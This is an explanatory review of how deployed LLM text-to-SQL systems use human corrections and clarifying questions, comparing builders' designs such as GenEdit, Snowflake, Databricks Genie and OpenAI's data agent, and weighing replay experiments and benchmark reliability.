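# Human correction and clarification in deployed LLM query systems

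## What correction loops and clarification loops are

A query system is software that turns a question in ordinary language into a formal query, runs it and returns the result. Current systems use a large language model (LLM) for the translation. The best-studied ones write SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a task researchers call text-to-SQL. A sales manager can use such a system to get a figure from the company's database without waiting for an analyst.

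The system sometimes translates a question into the wrong query, and people help in two ways. In a correction loop, people correct the output, and the system stores the correction and shows it to the model with later questions of the same kind. In a clarification loop, the system asks the user what a question means before it commits to one reading, then uses the reply to write the query. The reliability of the answers therefore depends on whether somebody notices a wrong figure or whether the user can say what she meant.

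### From a question to a number

Imagine an online shop whose manager types, in May 2026: "How many active customers did we have last quarter?" The system assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt holds the question, some instructions and the database's schema, which lists the tables and columns. From this the model may write:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)
FROM logins
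WHERE login_date >= '2026-01-01'
  AND login_date <  '2026-04-01';
```

The database runs the query and the manager reads a number, say 41,200, that doesn't show the choices behind it. The query counts people who logged in, though the manager may have meant people who bought something. It uses January to March as the quarter, though the shop's fiscal year may begin in February. It also counts accounts that the shop's engineers created to test the website. An analyst who knows about these accounts will later correct the query to exclude them.

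A silent error is a query that runs without complaint but returns a wrong result. If the model misspells a column name, the database returns an error message and the system can try again, but a silent error gives no such signal, and the wrong number can end up in a presentation. In *Improving the Human Factors Aspect of Database Interactions* (1978), Shneiderman expected this to be the main difficulty in debugging database requests, because a well-formed query produces a reasonable-looking result, so "how are users to know that there is a bug?" *Utilizing Past User Feedback for More Accurate Text-to-SQL* (Urban, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for the average number of items per order and the model averages o_number, a column of order identifiers. The user in the example notices the mistake, but she could as easily have believed the result.

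### Three causes of failure

The manager's question may have more than one meaning. "Active" could refer to the table of logins or the table of orders, and skill in SQL can't settle which one she meant. *CLARITY* (Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues, 2026), a test set from the software company Oracle, counts a term as ambiguous when it matches two or more columns or stored values. In such cases the system should ask the user. *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) compares asking with two alternatives by how much the user gets to know. It rates silently rewriting the question into a precise one as high risk, because the user never learns that the system made a choice. It rates answering every reading as low risk and asking as no risk. The last rating is generous, because users misread questions too, but the order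 seems right. Answering every reading also quickly becomes impractical, since two meanings of "active" and two of "quarter" already produce four numbers.

A different failure comes from missing local knowledge. Suppose the shop marks its test accounts with account type 9. No column name shows this, and the manager may never have heard of it, in which case asking her won't help. The remedy is to store a correction from somebody who does know. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) tested how much such knowledge matters by attaching short notes to its test questions, explaining for example that a basketball database records the position "center" as "C". GPT-4, the strongest model tested, got 34.88% of the questions right without the notes and 54.89% with them. That model is long outdated, but the human results are still relevant. People improved by almost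 the same amount, from 72.37% to 92.96%. A better model that inspects the stored rows could work out some of these conventions for itself, but it could hardly work out what type 9 means if nobody wrote it down.

Finally, the database may not contain the data needed to answer a question. If the shop deletes its login records after thirty days, neither a reply from the manager nor a correction from the analyst will recover last quarter's logins, and the system should say so. In a small experiment, Shneiderman found that people who wrote their requests in natural language posed about as many valid queries as people who used an artificial query language, but significantly more that the database could not answer. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) describes users who keep rephrasing questions about salaries to a system that holds no salary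 data, because they think the wording is at fault. An LLM can also mislead users by falling back on the nearest available column, counting buyers instead of logins, and returning a number anyway.

A word that is ambiguous in one company may have a fixed definition in another. If the shop's finance department has defined "active" as "placed an order in the past 90 days", the manager's question has only one correct reading. Asking her which reading she prefers may lead her to choose the wrong one, so a stored definition would serve her better. A system cannot tell from the schema alone whether a company has settled on a definition, so it may choose the wrong remedy.

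### How the two loops run

In the clarification loop, the system has to detect that "active" has two possible meanings. It then asks, "Do you mean customers who logged in, or customers who bought something?" and adds the reply to the prompt before writing the query. The manager supplies what she knows best and doesn't have to find any errors, but she can answer only if the system asks.

The correction loop starts after somebody has seen the result and objected. The analyst adds a condition that excludes account type 9, and the system saves the manager's question together with the corrected query. A correction can also be a comment in words, such as "leave out the test accounts". The loop then relies on in-context learning, an LLM's ability to pick up a task or a convention from text in its prompt without any change to its parameters, the numbers fixed in training. The saved pair serves as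 a demonstration, a worked example for the model to imitate. Demonstrations can have a large effect. Sarwar and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write out every valid SQL reading of questions with one ambiguous term, and it produced the exact set for 15.0% of them. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it did so for 50.3%.

A busy company soon has more saved corrections than a prompt can usefully hold, so the system must pick a few. This step is called retrieval, and it usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. In the version Urban and colleagues describe, the system computes an embedding for each past question. When a new question comes in, the system computes its embedding, finds the nearest past questions and gathers whatever it saved from those conversations. An LLM then selects the items relevant to the new question. In their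 order-number example, the system retrieves the user's comment that o_number is just an identifier when someone asks for the maximum number of items per order, and the model now counts the items correctly on the first attempt.

At the shop, when a colleague asks in August about active customers in Germany, retrieval finds the question from May and the model copies the exclusion of test accounts. It may well also copy the logins and the calendar quarter, which the analyst left unchanged and perhaps never considered.

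Retraining the model is expensive, according to Urban and colleagues, because it would have to be repeated regularly as new conversations arrive. Pasting the whole history into every prompt also fails, because the history can grow without limit. Storing examples also makes the system easier to supervise. A stored correction takes effect at once, and a person can read, edit or delete it, whereas nobody can remove a single lesson from a retrained model. However, a stored correction has no effect on a question when retrieval misses it, and the model may not follow it even when it is retrieved. Because one person's correction can change the answers other people get, a system may require each correction to pass a check by a person or a test suite before it is used.

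### How researchers score the answers

Most of the experiments on these loops report execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as a reference query written by a person. Li and colleagues define it for N questions. Let Vₙ be the result of the reference query for question n and V̂ₙ the result of the generated one. Then

EX = (number of questions for which V̂ₙ = Vₙ) / N.

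The measure sensibly ignores differences in how two people would write the same query, but it can also give a wrong query a full score. This happens to the uncorrected query for the shop if no test account logged in between January and March. And if the reference uses the calendar quarter, a system that answers for the fiscal quarter scores zero, even if its interpretation is reasonable.

Most of the questions come from two public test sets, *Spider* and BIRD. For *Spider*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had eleven students write 10,181 questions and 5,693 different queries for 200 databases, and kept the databases used for testing separate from those used for training. They excluded questions that need outside knowledge and ambiguous questions such as "What is the most popular class at University X?", where "popular" could refer to ratings or enrolment. They also spelled out abbreviated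 column names. BIRD, by Li and colleagues, is closer to real use, with 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 large, untidy databases, but its standard setting gives the model the local knowledge as notes. *Spider* therefore leaves out the difficulties that the two loops are meant to solve, while BIRD's notes provide one of the solutions in advance. To test a loop on either set, researchers must first restore the difficulty by making clear questions ambiguous or hiding the notes.

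The reference queries are also less reliable than they may seem. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used an AI agent to flag suspicious examples and had human experts decide on them. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow, a variant of Spider's successor. For example, one BIRD note wrongly equates "K-12", which includes kindergarten, with grades 1 through 12. Other questions count as errors because they are ambiguous and the reference query follows one reading without noting the ambiguity. When they corrected 100 BIRD questions and scored 16 systems again, some systems moved by as many as nine places, and one rose from seventh place to first as its score went from 62% to 81%. The new ranking is also tentative, since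 100 questions is a small sample. But when a test set has this many errors, a gain of two or three points is weak evidence that a loop helps.

### Origins

The idea of a database that questions its user goes back to Edgar F. Codd, who devised the relational model behind SQL databases. In a 1974 paper quoted in jpmonteiro's *Codd's Dream*, Codd wanted "casual users" to be able to state what they want in their own language, and warned designers not to assume that such users remember anything from earlier sessions. His proposal, Rendezvous, led to an experimental program that Codd, Arnold and colleagues at IBM documented in *RENDEZVOUS Version 1* (1978). Templeton and Burger's *Problems in Natural-Language Interface to DSMS with Examples from EUFID* describes how Rendezvous discussed the question with the user and withheld the formal query until the user was satisfied with the program's interpretation.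 Hainline (1986) quotes Codd as saying that a viable system must "talk back" to the user, in the user's language but more precisely. Shneiderman feared that the ambiguities of English would drive designers to "long and tedious clarification dialogs", a concern that has persisted.

Around 2019 the idea returned in interactive parsers built on neural networks. *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2019) describes a parser that builds a query piece by piece and checks the probability that the underlying model gives to each piece. If the probability falls below a threshold, the parser asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether it needs to return information about the column "place". After a "no", it rules that piece out and tries another. On WikiSQL, a collection of simple single-table questions, this raised one model's execution accuracy from 85.3% to 93.9% with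 an average of 0.77 questions per query. Asking about every piece raised it to 99.1% but took 6.6 questions. The user in these runs was a program that answered from the reference query, so it always gave a correct answer. Because the model's low confidence in its own output triggers the questions, the parser may not ask when the model is confident but wrong, for instance when it takes "active" to mean "logged in" and the manager means something else.

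### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on these loops comes from several kinds of sources, all with weaknesses. Builders' accounts, such as those of the text-to-SQL system GenEdit and OpenAI's in-house data agent, describe what companies actually run, but builders have a reason to present their products favorably and seldom report what would have happened without the loop. Replay experiments make that comparison by giving a system a series of questions with and without stored corrections. But the corrections usually derive from the reference answers, so they are better than those a hurried employee would write. Failure tests, which deliberately introduce wrong or outdated corrections, can establish that a kind of damage is possible but not how often it occurs at work.

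In decision theory, a clarification question is worth asking when the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it, outweighs the disadvantages of asking. Few companies have measured the probabilities and consequences needed to apply this rule. Labelled test sets check whether a model can tell an ambiguous question from a clear one, but any mistakes in the labels carry over into the results, and a model may recognise an ambiguity without being able to resolve it. Simulated conversations also score the final answer, but a user simulator, a program that plays the user and knows the true intent, tends to be more patient and consistent than a person. Studies of real users and reviewers avoid that problem, but they are expensive, so they tend to be small and short. Participants who work with unfamiliar data for an hour may also check a result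 quite differently from an analyst who has to answer for it.

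## Builders' accounts: how deployed systems store and reuse corrections

When the shop's analyst adds a condition to leave out account type 9, the system's builders have to decide what it should store. It could keep the whole query, the single condition or a sentence about test accounts. The correction could apply to the analyst alone or to the whole company, and it could take effect immediately or only after a check. Companies that run query systems have made these choices quite differently, and several have published how their systems work.

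The most detailed account is of GenEdit, a system from Distyl AI, which deploys AI for other businesses. The company presented it at a database conference in January 2025. Maamari, Landy and Mhedhbi report in *GenEdit* that in the early deployments, experts at the customer firms told engineers what was wrong, and the engineers changed the system's stored knowledge by hand. That could not scale to more customers and uses, so the company automated most of the work.

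### From a comment to a proposed edit

GenEdit keeps a knowledge set for each company, containing example queries with descriptions, plain-language instructions, and the relevant parts of the schema. The system fills this set from past query logs and company documents before anyone gives feedback, so a correction usually changes a set that already has content.

Maamari and colleagues describe one customer's question, with the business disguised. An analyst at a holding company asks for "our" five best and worst sports organisations in Canada by QoQFP, the company's abbreviation for quarter-over-quarter financial performance. GenEdit writes a query over all sports organisations, and the analyst comments, "I only care about our organizations." A colleague would understand this, but the model needs more information because the database marks ownership with the code COC in a separate column that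 the comment doesn't mention.

GenEdit turns the comment into edits in four automated steps, which Maamari and colleagues call operators:

1. It finds the examples and instructions behind the faulty query that have to do with the comment, and explains briefly why they are relevant.
2. It expands that explanation.
3. It plans the necessary changes step by step.
4. It writes out each revised example or instruction in full.

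For the sports question, this produces three proposals, two for examples and one for an instruction. The expert can accept, rewrite or ignore each one. An edit can also add or delete an entry, or change the retrieval instructions, since sometimes the right example was already in the store and the system failed to find it.

Deciding how general the edit should be requires care, because the analyst commented on one answer but the edit will affect every later question that retrieves the same entries. At the shop, "leave out the test accounts" could become a change to one example about active customers, or a general instruction that would produce a wrong answer for an engineer who wants to count the test accounts. The LLM proposes one or the other, and an expert who is thinking only of the original question may not notice the difference.

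GenEdit also stores its examples as fragments, whereas most systems keep a whole question with a whole query. It rewrites each query as a series of named subqueries, cuts these into single clauses and describes each clause in words. For a new question, one LLM call writes a plan in which each step pairs a description with SQL modelled on the stored fragments, and a second call writes the query from the plan. The plan for the sports question has 24 steps. Fragments suit corrections well because they can be reused across questions. The ownership condition, for example, is as useful for a question about viewers as for one about revenue. If the shop stored the type-9 condition by itself, the query for the August question about Germany would exclude test accounts without also including the logins and calendar quarter that came with that condition in May. However, a fragment no longer shows which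 question it was meant for.

Commercial products achieve a similar result in a different way. Snowflake, a cloud database company, sells a query system called Cortex Analyst that works from a semantic model, which describes a company's tables and metrics in business terms. Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries* gives an example similar to the shop's: "How many active users did we have last month?" From the approved query for that question, the software infers how the company defines "active" and proposes a reusable filter with that definition. Its competitor Databricks offers a similar feature in Genie, where a company sets up an "agent" for a chosen set of tables and the agent's authors can define named filters and measures. According to Databricks' *Tune Genie Agent quality*, these filters and measures give more consistent results than text instructions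 because Genie applies their logic as written instead of interpreting it.

### Tests before a correction takes effect

Once the expert accepts an edit, GenEdit stages it in a copy of the deployed system. The expert regenerates the query there and comments again if the result is still wrong. Maamari and colleagues expect this to encourage feedback as well, because people see at once that their comment made a difference. When the expert submits the edits, GenEdit runs regression tests, which repeat questions with known answers to check that the system still answers them correctly. Edits that pass then wait for a person's approval.

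The regenerated query shows that the edit fixes the query for the question that prompted it, and the regression tests show that some older questions still work. The correction is stored for the sake of questions colleagues will ask later, but neither check covers those, so the approver has to judge the edit's effect on them by reading it. Maamari and colleagues planned to check only a few selected reference queries in their demonstration, and such a short list could easily miss damage to a rarely asked question.

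OpenAI runs similar tests on the data agent that its own employees use. In *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) describe a set of questions about important metrics, each with a human-written reference query. The agent answers each question, and an LLM grader compares both the SQL and the resulting data with the reference, allowing for harmless differences such as an extra column. These tests run continuously during development, and Xu and colleagues write that without them "regressions are inevitable and invisible."

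Such a test proves little if the system can look up the answer. Suppose the shop saves its corrected query for active customers and also uses it as a test. The model can then get full marks by copying the stored query, even if it would handle a slightly different question badly. Snowflake avoids this by making a temporary copy of the semantic model without the queries chosen for the test, according to its *Cortex Analyst evaluations*. The copy keeps the other stored queries, which guide the model as usual. Databricks keeps its test questions, which it calls benchmarks, separate from the examples that Genie learns from, according to its *Genie Agents concepts*.

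In standard chat mode, Genie's testing scores a result as good if its numbers round to the same four significant digits as the reference, according to Databricks' *Test and monitor a Genie Agent*. If the shop had 41,203 active accounts and five of them were test accounts, the right answer would be 41,198. Both round to 41,200, so a query that ignored the analyst's correction would pass. The rule sensibly allows for harmless rounding differences, but it also hides the kind of small errors that people store corrections to prevent. Snowflake warns that the results for a test question about "last quarter" may change over time, and recommends absolute dates.

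### Who may change other people's answers

The GenEdit paper says edits "currently" require human approval as a final step, which leaves open whether the requirement is meant to be permanent. It doesn't specify who approves edits, or whether the approver must be someone other than the expert who wrote the edit.

OpenAI's procedure is much lighter. The company's data platform has more than 3,500 internal users and some 70,000 datasets, many of them similar. When a user corrects the agent, or the agent finds something useful on its own, it offers to save what it has learned. Memories can be personal or global, and users can also write and edit them by hand. They are meant to keep details that the agent could hardly infer from other sources. In one case, the agent had to filter for a particular experiment by an exact string defined in the company's code, and without the memory it would have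 guessed at a match.

Xu and colleagues describe no approval step for global memories, so an employee with a mistaken idea about a metric could apparently change the answers that colleagues in other departments receive. The regression tests offer some protection, but they cover important metrics for which somebody has written a reference query. Memory is meant for obscure details, and the tests would probably miss a wrong memory about a little-known experiment. There was some central control at the start: Emma Tang, one of the builders, told VentureBeat that they launched department by department and curated memory and context for each group.

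Databricks separates reporting a wrong answer from correcting the agent. In its Genie system, each answer comes with the question "Is this correct?", and a user can reply "Yes", "Fix it" or "Request review". "Fix it" can produce a new answer for that user, but Databricks states that user feedback alone doesn't change an agent's behavior. Someone with permission to edit the agent must correct the SQL, run it and save it as an example. Review requests go to users with a higher level of permission, who can see the exchange and confirm or correct the answer.

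This protects other users from a colleague's misunderstanding, but it means that a good correction waits until an editor has time for it, and everyone else who asks in the meantime gets the same wrong answer. The documentation also doesn't describe a second check on the editors. An assistant called Genie Code can draft the changes for an editor to accept. In Databricks' example, the editor tells it that the first fiscal quarter runs from February through April, the convention the shop's manager may have had in mind.

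At LinkedIn, employees can change the store directly. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal chatbot that helps people write queries in the company's SQL editor. A user can mark a notebook as "Certified", which adds its queries to the examples, or write down domain knowledge, which takes effect instantly. Chen and colleagues mention no second reviewer. The chatbot retrieves domain knowledge by product area, table, column or user, which limits how far each entry reaches. This is partly for correctness, because a correction that is right for one team can be wrong if applied across the company. Chen and colleagues point out, for example, that "click-through rate" means different things to employees who work on notifications and those who work on search.

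A query can also be called "verified" without a person having looked at it. *SQLGenie* (Ghosh, Jain and Yenigalla, 2025) describes a system at Amazon that uses several LLMs to handle a new kind of question. One plans the query and lists the information needed, another looks that information up in internal documents or on the web, a third writes the SQL, and a critic checks for errors. If the system resolves all the critic's objections, it stores the question and query in an "Example Bank" for later use.

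When a user complains, the system reruns the process several times in the background, with more randomness and longer reasoning, and combines the results into a better query for next time. The user has only indicated that something was wrong, and an LLM supplies the correction. That may work well for a faulty join between two tables, but not for an unwritten convention such as account type 9, where the bank could end up holding the same mistake labeled "verified".

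### How a stored correction reaches a new question

SQLGenie reuses old queries because most requests repeated an earlier one with a different date, filter or product. When its designers analysed 14,000 SQL queries, 350 templates accounted for about 13,100 of them. To find the right template, the system replaces names, numbers and codes in the question with a placeholder before it computes the embedding. A question about influencers aged 18 in San Francisco then becomes identical to one about influencers aged 30 in Tokyo. At the shop, questions about active customers in Germany and in France would match perfectly. That helps if the same rules apply to both countries, but the placeholder also hides any difference between them.

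The system uses stored examples only if their similarity to the new question exceeds a threshold, which Ghosh and colleagues set at 0.75. Otherwise, it uses the slower process with the planner and the critic. According to Snowflake's *Mining Query History to Build Better Semantic Models for AI* (2026), Snowflake's system can skip generation and return the stored SQL when it finds an exact match, and it adds queries for similar questions to the prompt as examples.

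An exact match makes the answer predictable and takes little computation, but it does not establish what the user meant. People in marketing and finance can ask about active customers in the same words and want different figures. In chat mode, Databricks' Genie labels a result as a verified answer when it uses the exact text of a stored query with adjustable values. The documentation says this gives users "an extra layer of confidence". The label is accurate about where the SQL came from, but a manager may well take it to mean that the number is right for her purpose.

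Some of these stored examples come from query logs rather than corrections. *ADEPT-SQL* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for a PetroChina petrochemical company. The system searches the database's log for queries that have run successfully more than three times, an LLM writes a question for each, and domain experts confirm the pair. Snowflake does the same on a larger scale, with an index of billions of queries from the past 90 days. It looks for frequent queries that contain some analysis and leaves out simple table previews.

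A query can be frequent in a log and still be wrong, as it would be if a dashboard counted test accounts every morning. Both systems therefore rely on a person to accept the candidates. Snowflake's *Suggestions for semantic models and views* describes a queue in which a reviewer can accept, edit or dismiss each suggestion, and nothing enters the model automatically. These suggestions are harder to review than corrections, because a correction comes with a complaint about what was wrong, while a suggestion from the log comes with a fluent question that an LLM wrote to fit the SQL.

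### Keeping the origin and undoing a change

When a stored correction causes a wrong answer, someone has to find the entry and repair the store. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* lists each entry's fields as a name, the question, the SQL and, optionally, who verified it and when. The system's response also identifies the stored query it used, so a team could trace a strange figure to that query and then to the analyst who approved it. Because the verifier's name and the date are optional, a hurried team may leave them out.

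Repairing the store can be difficult. In GenEdit, a single comment may lead to three edits, and later edits may build on those. Deleting one entry would leave the other two in place and wouldn't restore the earlier wording of an instruction. GenEdit therefore logs every edit that comes from feedback and lets experts restore the whole knowledge set to an earlier checkpoint. Doing so presumably also removes the good edits made since then, unless somebody adds them again.

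Cube makes software for defining business metrics. Its *Certified queries* has customers keep their approved queries as code in a repository, so a team that uses version control can see and reverse each change with little extra work. Databricks lets editors remove an example from a Genie agent, and its *Create and manage a Genie Agent* suggests copying an agent to try out changes without affecting the original. Genie limits each agent to 100 instructions and examples, few enough for one person to check for contradictions, as Databricks asks authors to do.

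The table compares the main designs. Where it gives "none described", the builders may have a procedure that they haven't published.

| System | Who may add a correction | Who approves it | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEdit | Experts at the customer company | A person, after regression tests | Users of that company's knowledge set | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
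| OpenAI's data agent | Users, often at the agent's suggestion | The user who saves it; no second check described | One user or everyone | Edit the memory |
| SQLGenie | The system itself, sometimes after a complaint | An LLM critic | Users of the shared Example Bank | None described |
| LinkedIn's chatbot | Users | The user who certifies or writes it; no second check described | Depends on product area, table, column or user | None described |
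| Snowflake Cortex Analyst | People who edit the semantic model | The person who saves or accepts it | Everyone who uses that model | Change the model file |
| Databricks Genie | People with edit permission | The editor; no second check described | Everyone who uses that agent | Edit or remove the entry |

Only GenEdit combines tests, a separate approval step and a full history. Its customers also have the most complicated queries, so a wrong edit may be harder to spot there than in a store of short examples.

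### When the user does not reply

OpenAI's agent also asks a clarifying question when the user's instructions are unclear or incomplete, and uses a default if nobody replies. Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about business growth without naming a period, in which case the agent may assume the last seven or 30 days.

The default is useful because employees also use the agent in the chat program Slack, where someone may ask a question and then go into a meeting. If the agent waited for a reply, they could come back an hour later and find no answer. But growth can be positive over seven days and negative over 30, so the finished answer they find may be misleading if the agent assumed the wrong period. The agent adds a summary of its assumptions and links to the underlying results. This makes the default safer than silently rewriting the question, which Tanjim and colleagues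 rated as high risk, but only if the user reads the summary. Xu and colleagues don't report how often people reply, or how often the default was what they wanted.

LinkedIn's chatbot also lists "assumptions to verify" beside each query. Genie can ask a follow-up question when it cannot generate an answer. Like Yao and colleagues' parser, it may therefore not ask when the model confidently picks the wrong interpretation.

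### What the builders measured

Maamari and colleagues ran an ablation on GenEdit, removing one component at a time and measuring the drop in accuracy. They used GPT-4o and a 10% sample of BIRD's development questions. The full system reached an execution accuracy of 60.61%. Removing the instructions lowered it by 10.61 points, removing the SQL fragments from the plan lowered it by 9.85, and removing the examples lowered it by only 1.52.

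The percentages imply a sample of 132 questions, so 1.52 points is a difference of two questions. That number is uncertain, because the paper's scores for simple, moderate and challenging questions add up to a loss of four. Either difference is too small to support a conclusion, given how many errors Jin and Zhu found in BIRD's reference queries. Maamari and colleagues note that the result doesn't mean examples are useless, since the fragments in the plan come from the examples.

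More importantly, this experiment removes parts of the machinery that writes queries and doesn't test the correction loop, because no expert's comment changed the knowledge set along the way. Maamari and colleagues say they measure the loop in production by how many proposed edits experts accept unchanged and how many they accept after more work, but they give no values for either. High values would show that experts liked the proposals, but not that later answers improved.

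A simpler system from the GenEdit team scored 67.21% on BIRD, well above GenEdit, but the team uses GenEdit with its customers because the simpler system can't handle queries as complex as theirs. The team gives no figure to support this judgement, though it meant reporting a lower headline score. The judgement is a reason to be careful with conclusions from public test sets, including those in GenEdit's own ablation.

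Chen and colleagues tested LinkedIn's chatbot on 133 questions collected from experts in ten product areas and had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers rated 4 or 5, meaning correct or close to it, was 49% for a version with example queries and 24% for the same version without them. Adding domain knowledge and explanations of company jargon to the version with examples lowered the share to 42%. It recovered to 48% when they also added information about which tables are popular and how people usually join them.

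Chen and colleagues suspect that irrelevant notes caused the seven-point drop. It may also be chance, since the drop amounts to about nine questions and they ran each version once. But users' own notes belong to this category, and they are the ones that take effect instantly. The gain from examples is too large to dismiss as chance, though many of those examples came from code and internal wikis and were never corrections.

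The rating scale is also lenient for someone who needs a correct number. An answer with the wrong date filter can still earn a 4, so a query that used the calendar quarter when the shop's manager meant the fiscal quarter could count as a success. Human experts rated 124 answers from the production version and gave 53% of them a 4 or 5. The most common fault was an incorrect filter, which occurred in 24% of cases.

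At Amazon, reuse seems to have improved speed more than accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues tested two versions of SQLGenie on about 2,460 internal questions with manually verified queries. The hybrid version, which reuses stored examples where it can, got 81.5% right and took 13.9 seconds per question. The version that relies on the slower reasoning process got 84.6% right and took 48.7 seconds. A company may sensibly accept accuracy three points lower to get answers in less than a third of the time. Since the slower version also makes many more LLM calls, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stored examples.

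OpenAI's evidence for memory is a single query about the daily users of ChatGPT's image generator. The agent finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds with memory, but was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds without it. Memory plausibly helped the agent find the right tables, since the company has 70,000 datasets. But the builders chose the example and compared only the time, so it doesn't show whether memory makes answers more accurate.

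These accounts are good evidence that the designs work well enough for people to use. LinkedIn's chatbot has had more than 300 weekly users since July 2024, and in a survey 95% of respondents rated its queries as at least passable with some changes. The accounts also record problems that a laboratory would miss, such as engineers who can't keep up with comments. They are much weaker evidence about failures. Maamari and colleagues list mistakes in the stored examples among the common causes of faulty queries, and Snowflake warns that inaccurate entries can make answers worse, but neither reports how often this happens. None of the builders reports how many bad corrections passed review or how often anyone had to undo one.

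None of these accounts compares the same system on the same questions before and after people corrected it. Some of the products already have the tools to do this. For example, a Databricks customer could copy an agent, delete the saved corrections from the copy, and run last month's questions through both.

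## Replay experiments: whether stored corrections improve later answers

Researchers have tested whether stored corrections improve later answers, a comparison missing from the builders' accounts, but they used test sets rather than a company's own questions. In a replay experiment, they split a test set into two parts. The system collects corrections while answering the first part, then answers the second part once with the stored corrections and once without them. The model, database and questions are the same both times, so any difference in execution accuracy comes from the corrections or from chance.

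Suppose the shop has 100 questions with correct queries. The system attempts 70 of them, somebody corrects its mistakes, and the corrected queries go into the store. If the system gets 12 of the remaining 30 right without the store and 15 with it, the store has raised accuracy on those 30 from 40% to 50%.

A net gain can hide some damage. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, write the change in accuracy as

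ΔEX = (N_fix − N_reg) / M

where M is the number of future questions, N_fix counts the wrong answers that became right, and N_reg counts the right answers that became wrong. The shop's three extra correct answers could be three repairs, or eight repairs and five new errors. A manager whose weekly figure used to be right would notice the difference, but most of these experiments report only the net change.

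### An early store of comments

In *MemPrompt*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 with a correction loop that stored only users' comments. For example, a user asks which word is similar to "good", and GPT-3 answers with a word that sounds similar. GPT-3 also outputs its interpretation of the question, so users can object to it even if they don't know the answer. The user explains that "similar to" refers to meaning, and the system attaches this comment to later questions that resemble the first.

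A program simulated the user and commented on only some of GPT-3's mistakes. On five kinds of questions about words, the share that GPT-3 interpreted correctly rose from 37% to 98%. Filling the prompt with the most recent comments, relevant or not, raised that share to 80%. Moral judgements about everyday situations were harder, because two situations can raise the same issue without sharing any words. Accuracy on these judgements rose from 34.4% to 45.2%, compared with 38.5% using a standard retrieval method.

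The word questions suited this design because one sentence states the whole correction and the same few misunderstandings recur. But a query on a company database depends on tables, joins and codes that a short comment usually leaves out.

### Four ways to keep a correction

Urban and colleagues compared several ways of storing a correction to a database query. They treated 70% of each data set as the past and the other 30% as the future. One data set was the development set of BIRD, which covers 11 databases. Another was Fiben, a single financial database with 152 tables. The third, Fleet-Sweep, is internal to Amazon and has 500 questions about a database that tracks the use of Redshift, the company's data warehouse. Its queries come from a real log, but a language model wrote the questions to go with them.

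None of these sets includes conversations, so they were simulated with two models. Claude 3 Sonnet or the smaller Claude 3 Haiku wrote the queries, and Llama 3.1 405B played the user. The simulated user was given the correct query and its result, and could find mistakes by comparing Claude's version with the correct one. It accepted a query once the result matched the reference, and ended the conversation after five failed attempts. In the main experiments, the system learned only from conversations that ended in acceptance.

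The table gives the four stored forms, with an example of each from the shop and Sonnet's accuracy on the future questions in percent.

| Stored form | Example from the shop | BIRD | Fiben | Fleet-Sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 44.0 | 34.2 | 12.8 |
| Raw comment | "Leave out the test accounts." | 43.8 | 32.9 | 16.7 |
| Comment with its context | "When counting active customers, leave out the test accounts." | 42.8 | 34.2 | 16.7 |
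| Summary | "Account type 9 marks test accounts." | 44.5 | 30.1 | 14.1 |
| Question-query pair | The manager's question with the corrected query | 48.5 | 39.7 | 19.9 |

The retrieval method was the same for all four forms. Pairs helped both models on all three data sets. Comments and summaries had mixed effects. On Fiben, for example, summaries lowered Haiku's accuracy from 23.3% to 13.7%. The Fiben results are based on about 73 future questions, so Sonnet's gain from pairs there is four questions. Sonnet's gain on BIRD is somewhat firmer, at about 21 questions out of 460.

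When Urban and colleagues put the same five correct examples into every prompt, Sonnet's accuracy on BIRD didn't improve, so it benefited from examples that fitted the question. Haiku gained 4.5 points from the fixed examples and 7.4 from the retrieved pairs, so more than half of its improvement may have come simply from seeing some correct queries. When the team pasted up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of past conversations into the prompt, Sonnet reached 47.8% on BIRD, slightly less than with a few well-chosen pairs.

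Comments and summaries were more useful when the prompt also contained pairs. Adding summaries increased Sonnet's gain from 4.5 to 6.2 points on BIRD and from 5.5 to 6.8 on Fiben, a difference of one question on Fiben. Adding contextual comments increased Haiku's gain on Fiben from 15.0 to 20.5 points, but adding summaries instead reduced it to 12.3.

The largest improvement that Urban and colleagues report, 14.9 points for Sonnet with pairs and summaries on Fleet-Sweep, is doubtful. Sonnet's gain there from pairs alone works out to 7.1 points in their table of single forms but 9.2 in their table of combinations. For Haiku, the two values are 4.5 and 9.6. The percentages in the first table are consistent with a set of 156 future questions, but gains of 9.2 and 14.9 points don't correspond to a whole number of questions in a set that size. The two tables may come from different subsets, but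 Urban and colleagues don't explain the difference. The BIRD and Fiben values agree across both tables.

### Why a finished query helps more than the comment behind it

People write a comment to fix the query in front of them, so they don't mention what it already gets right. "Leave out the test accounts," like the sports analyst's comment to GenEdit, omits the column and the code that the corrected query contains. The final query also incorporates every comment from the conversation, as Urban and colleagues point out. Because it is already in SQL, the model can copy a condition from it instead of translating a sentence and perhaps getting it wrong.

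A comment can also contain an instruction that suits only the old question. In the order-number example, the user told the system to group by o_number, which would be wrong for a query that needs no grouping. Adding the context ("if you want to count the items per order") avoids this, but the comment then applies to very few questions. It still omits the general fact that o_number is an identifier, which the summary is meant to provide.

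Pairs have a weakness too, because they don't show the model which part of the stored query was the correction, as with the August question about Germany. A summary explains the exclusion of type 9 and the pair shows how to write it, which may be why the two work well together.

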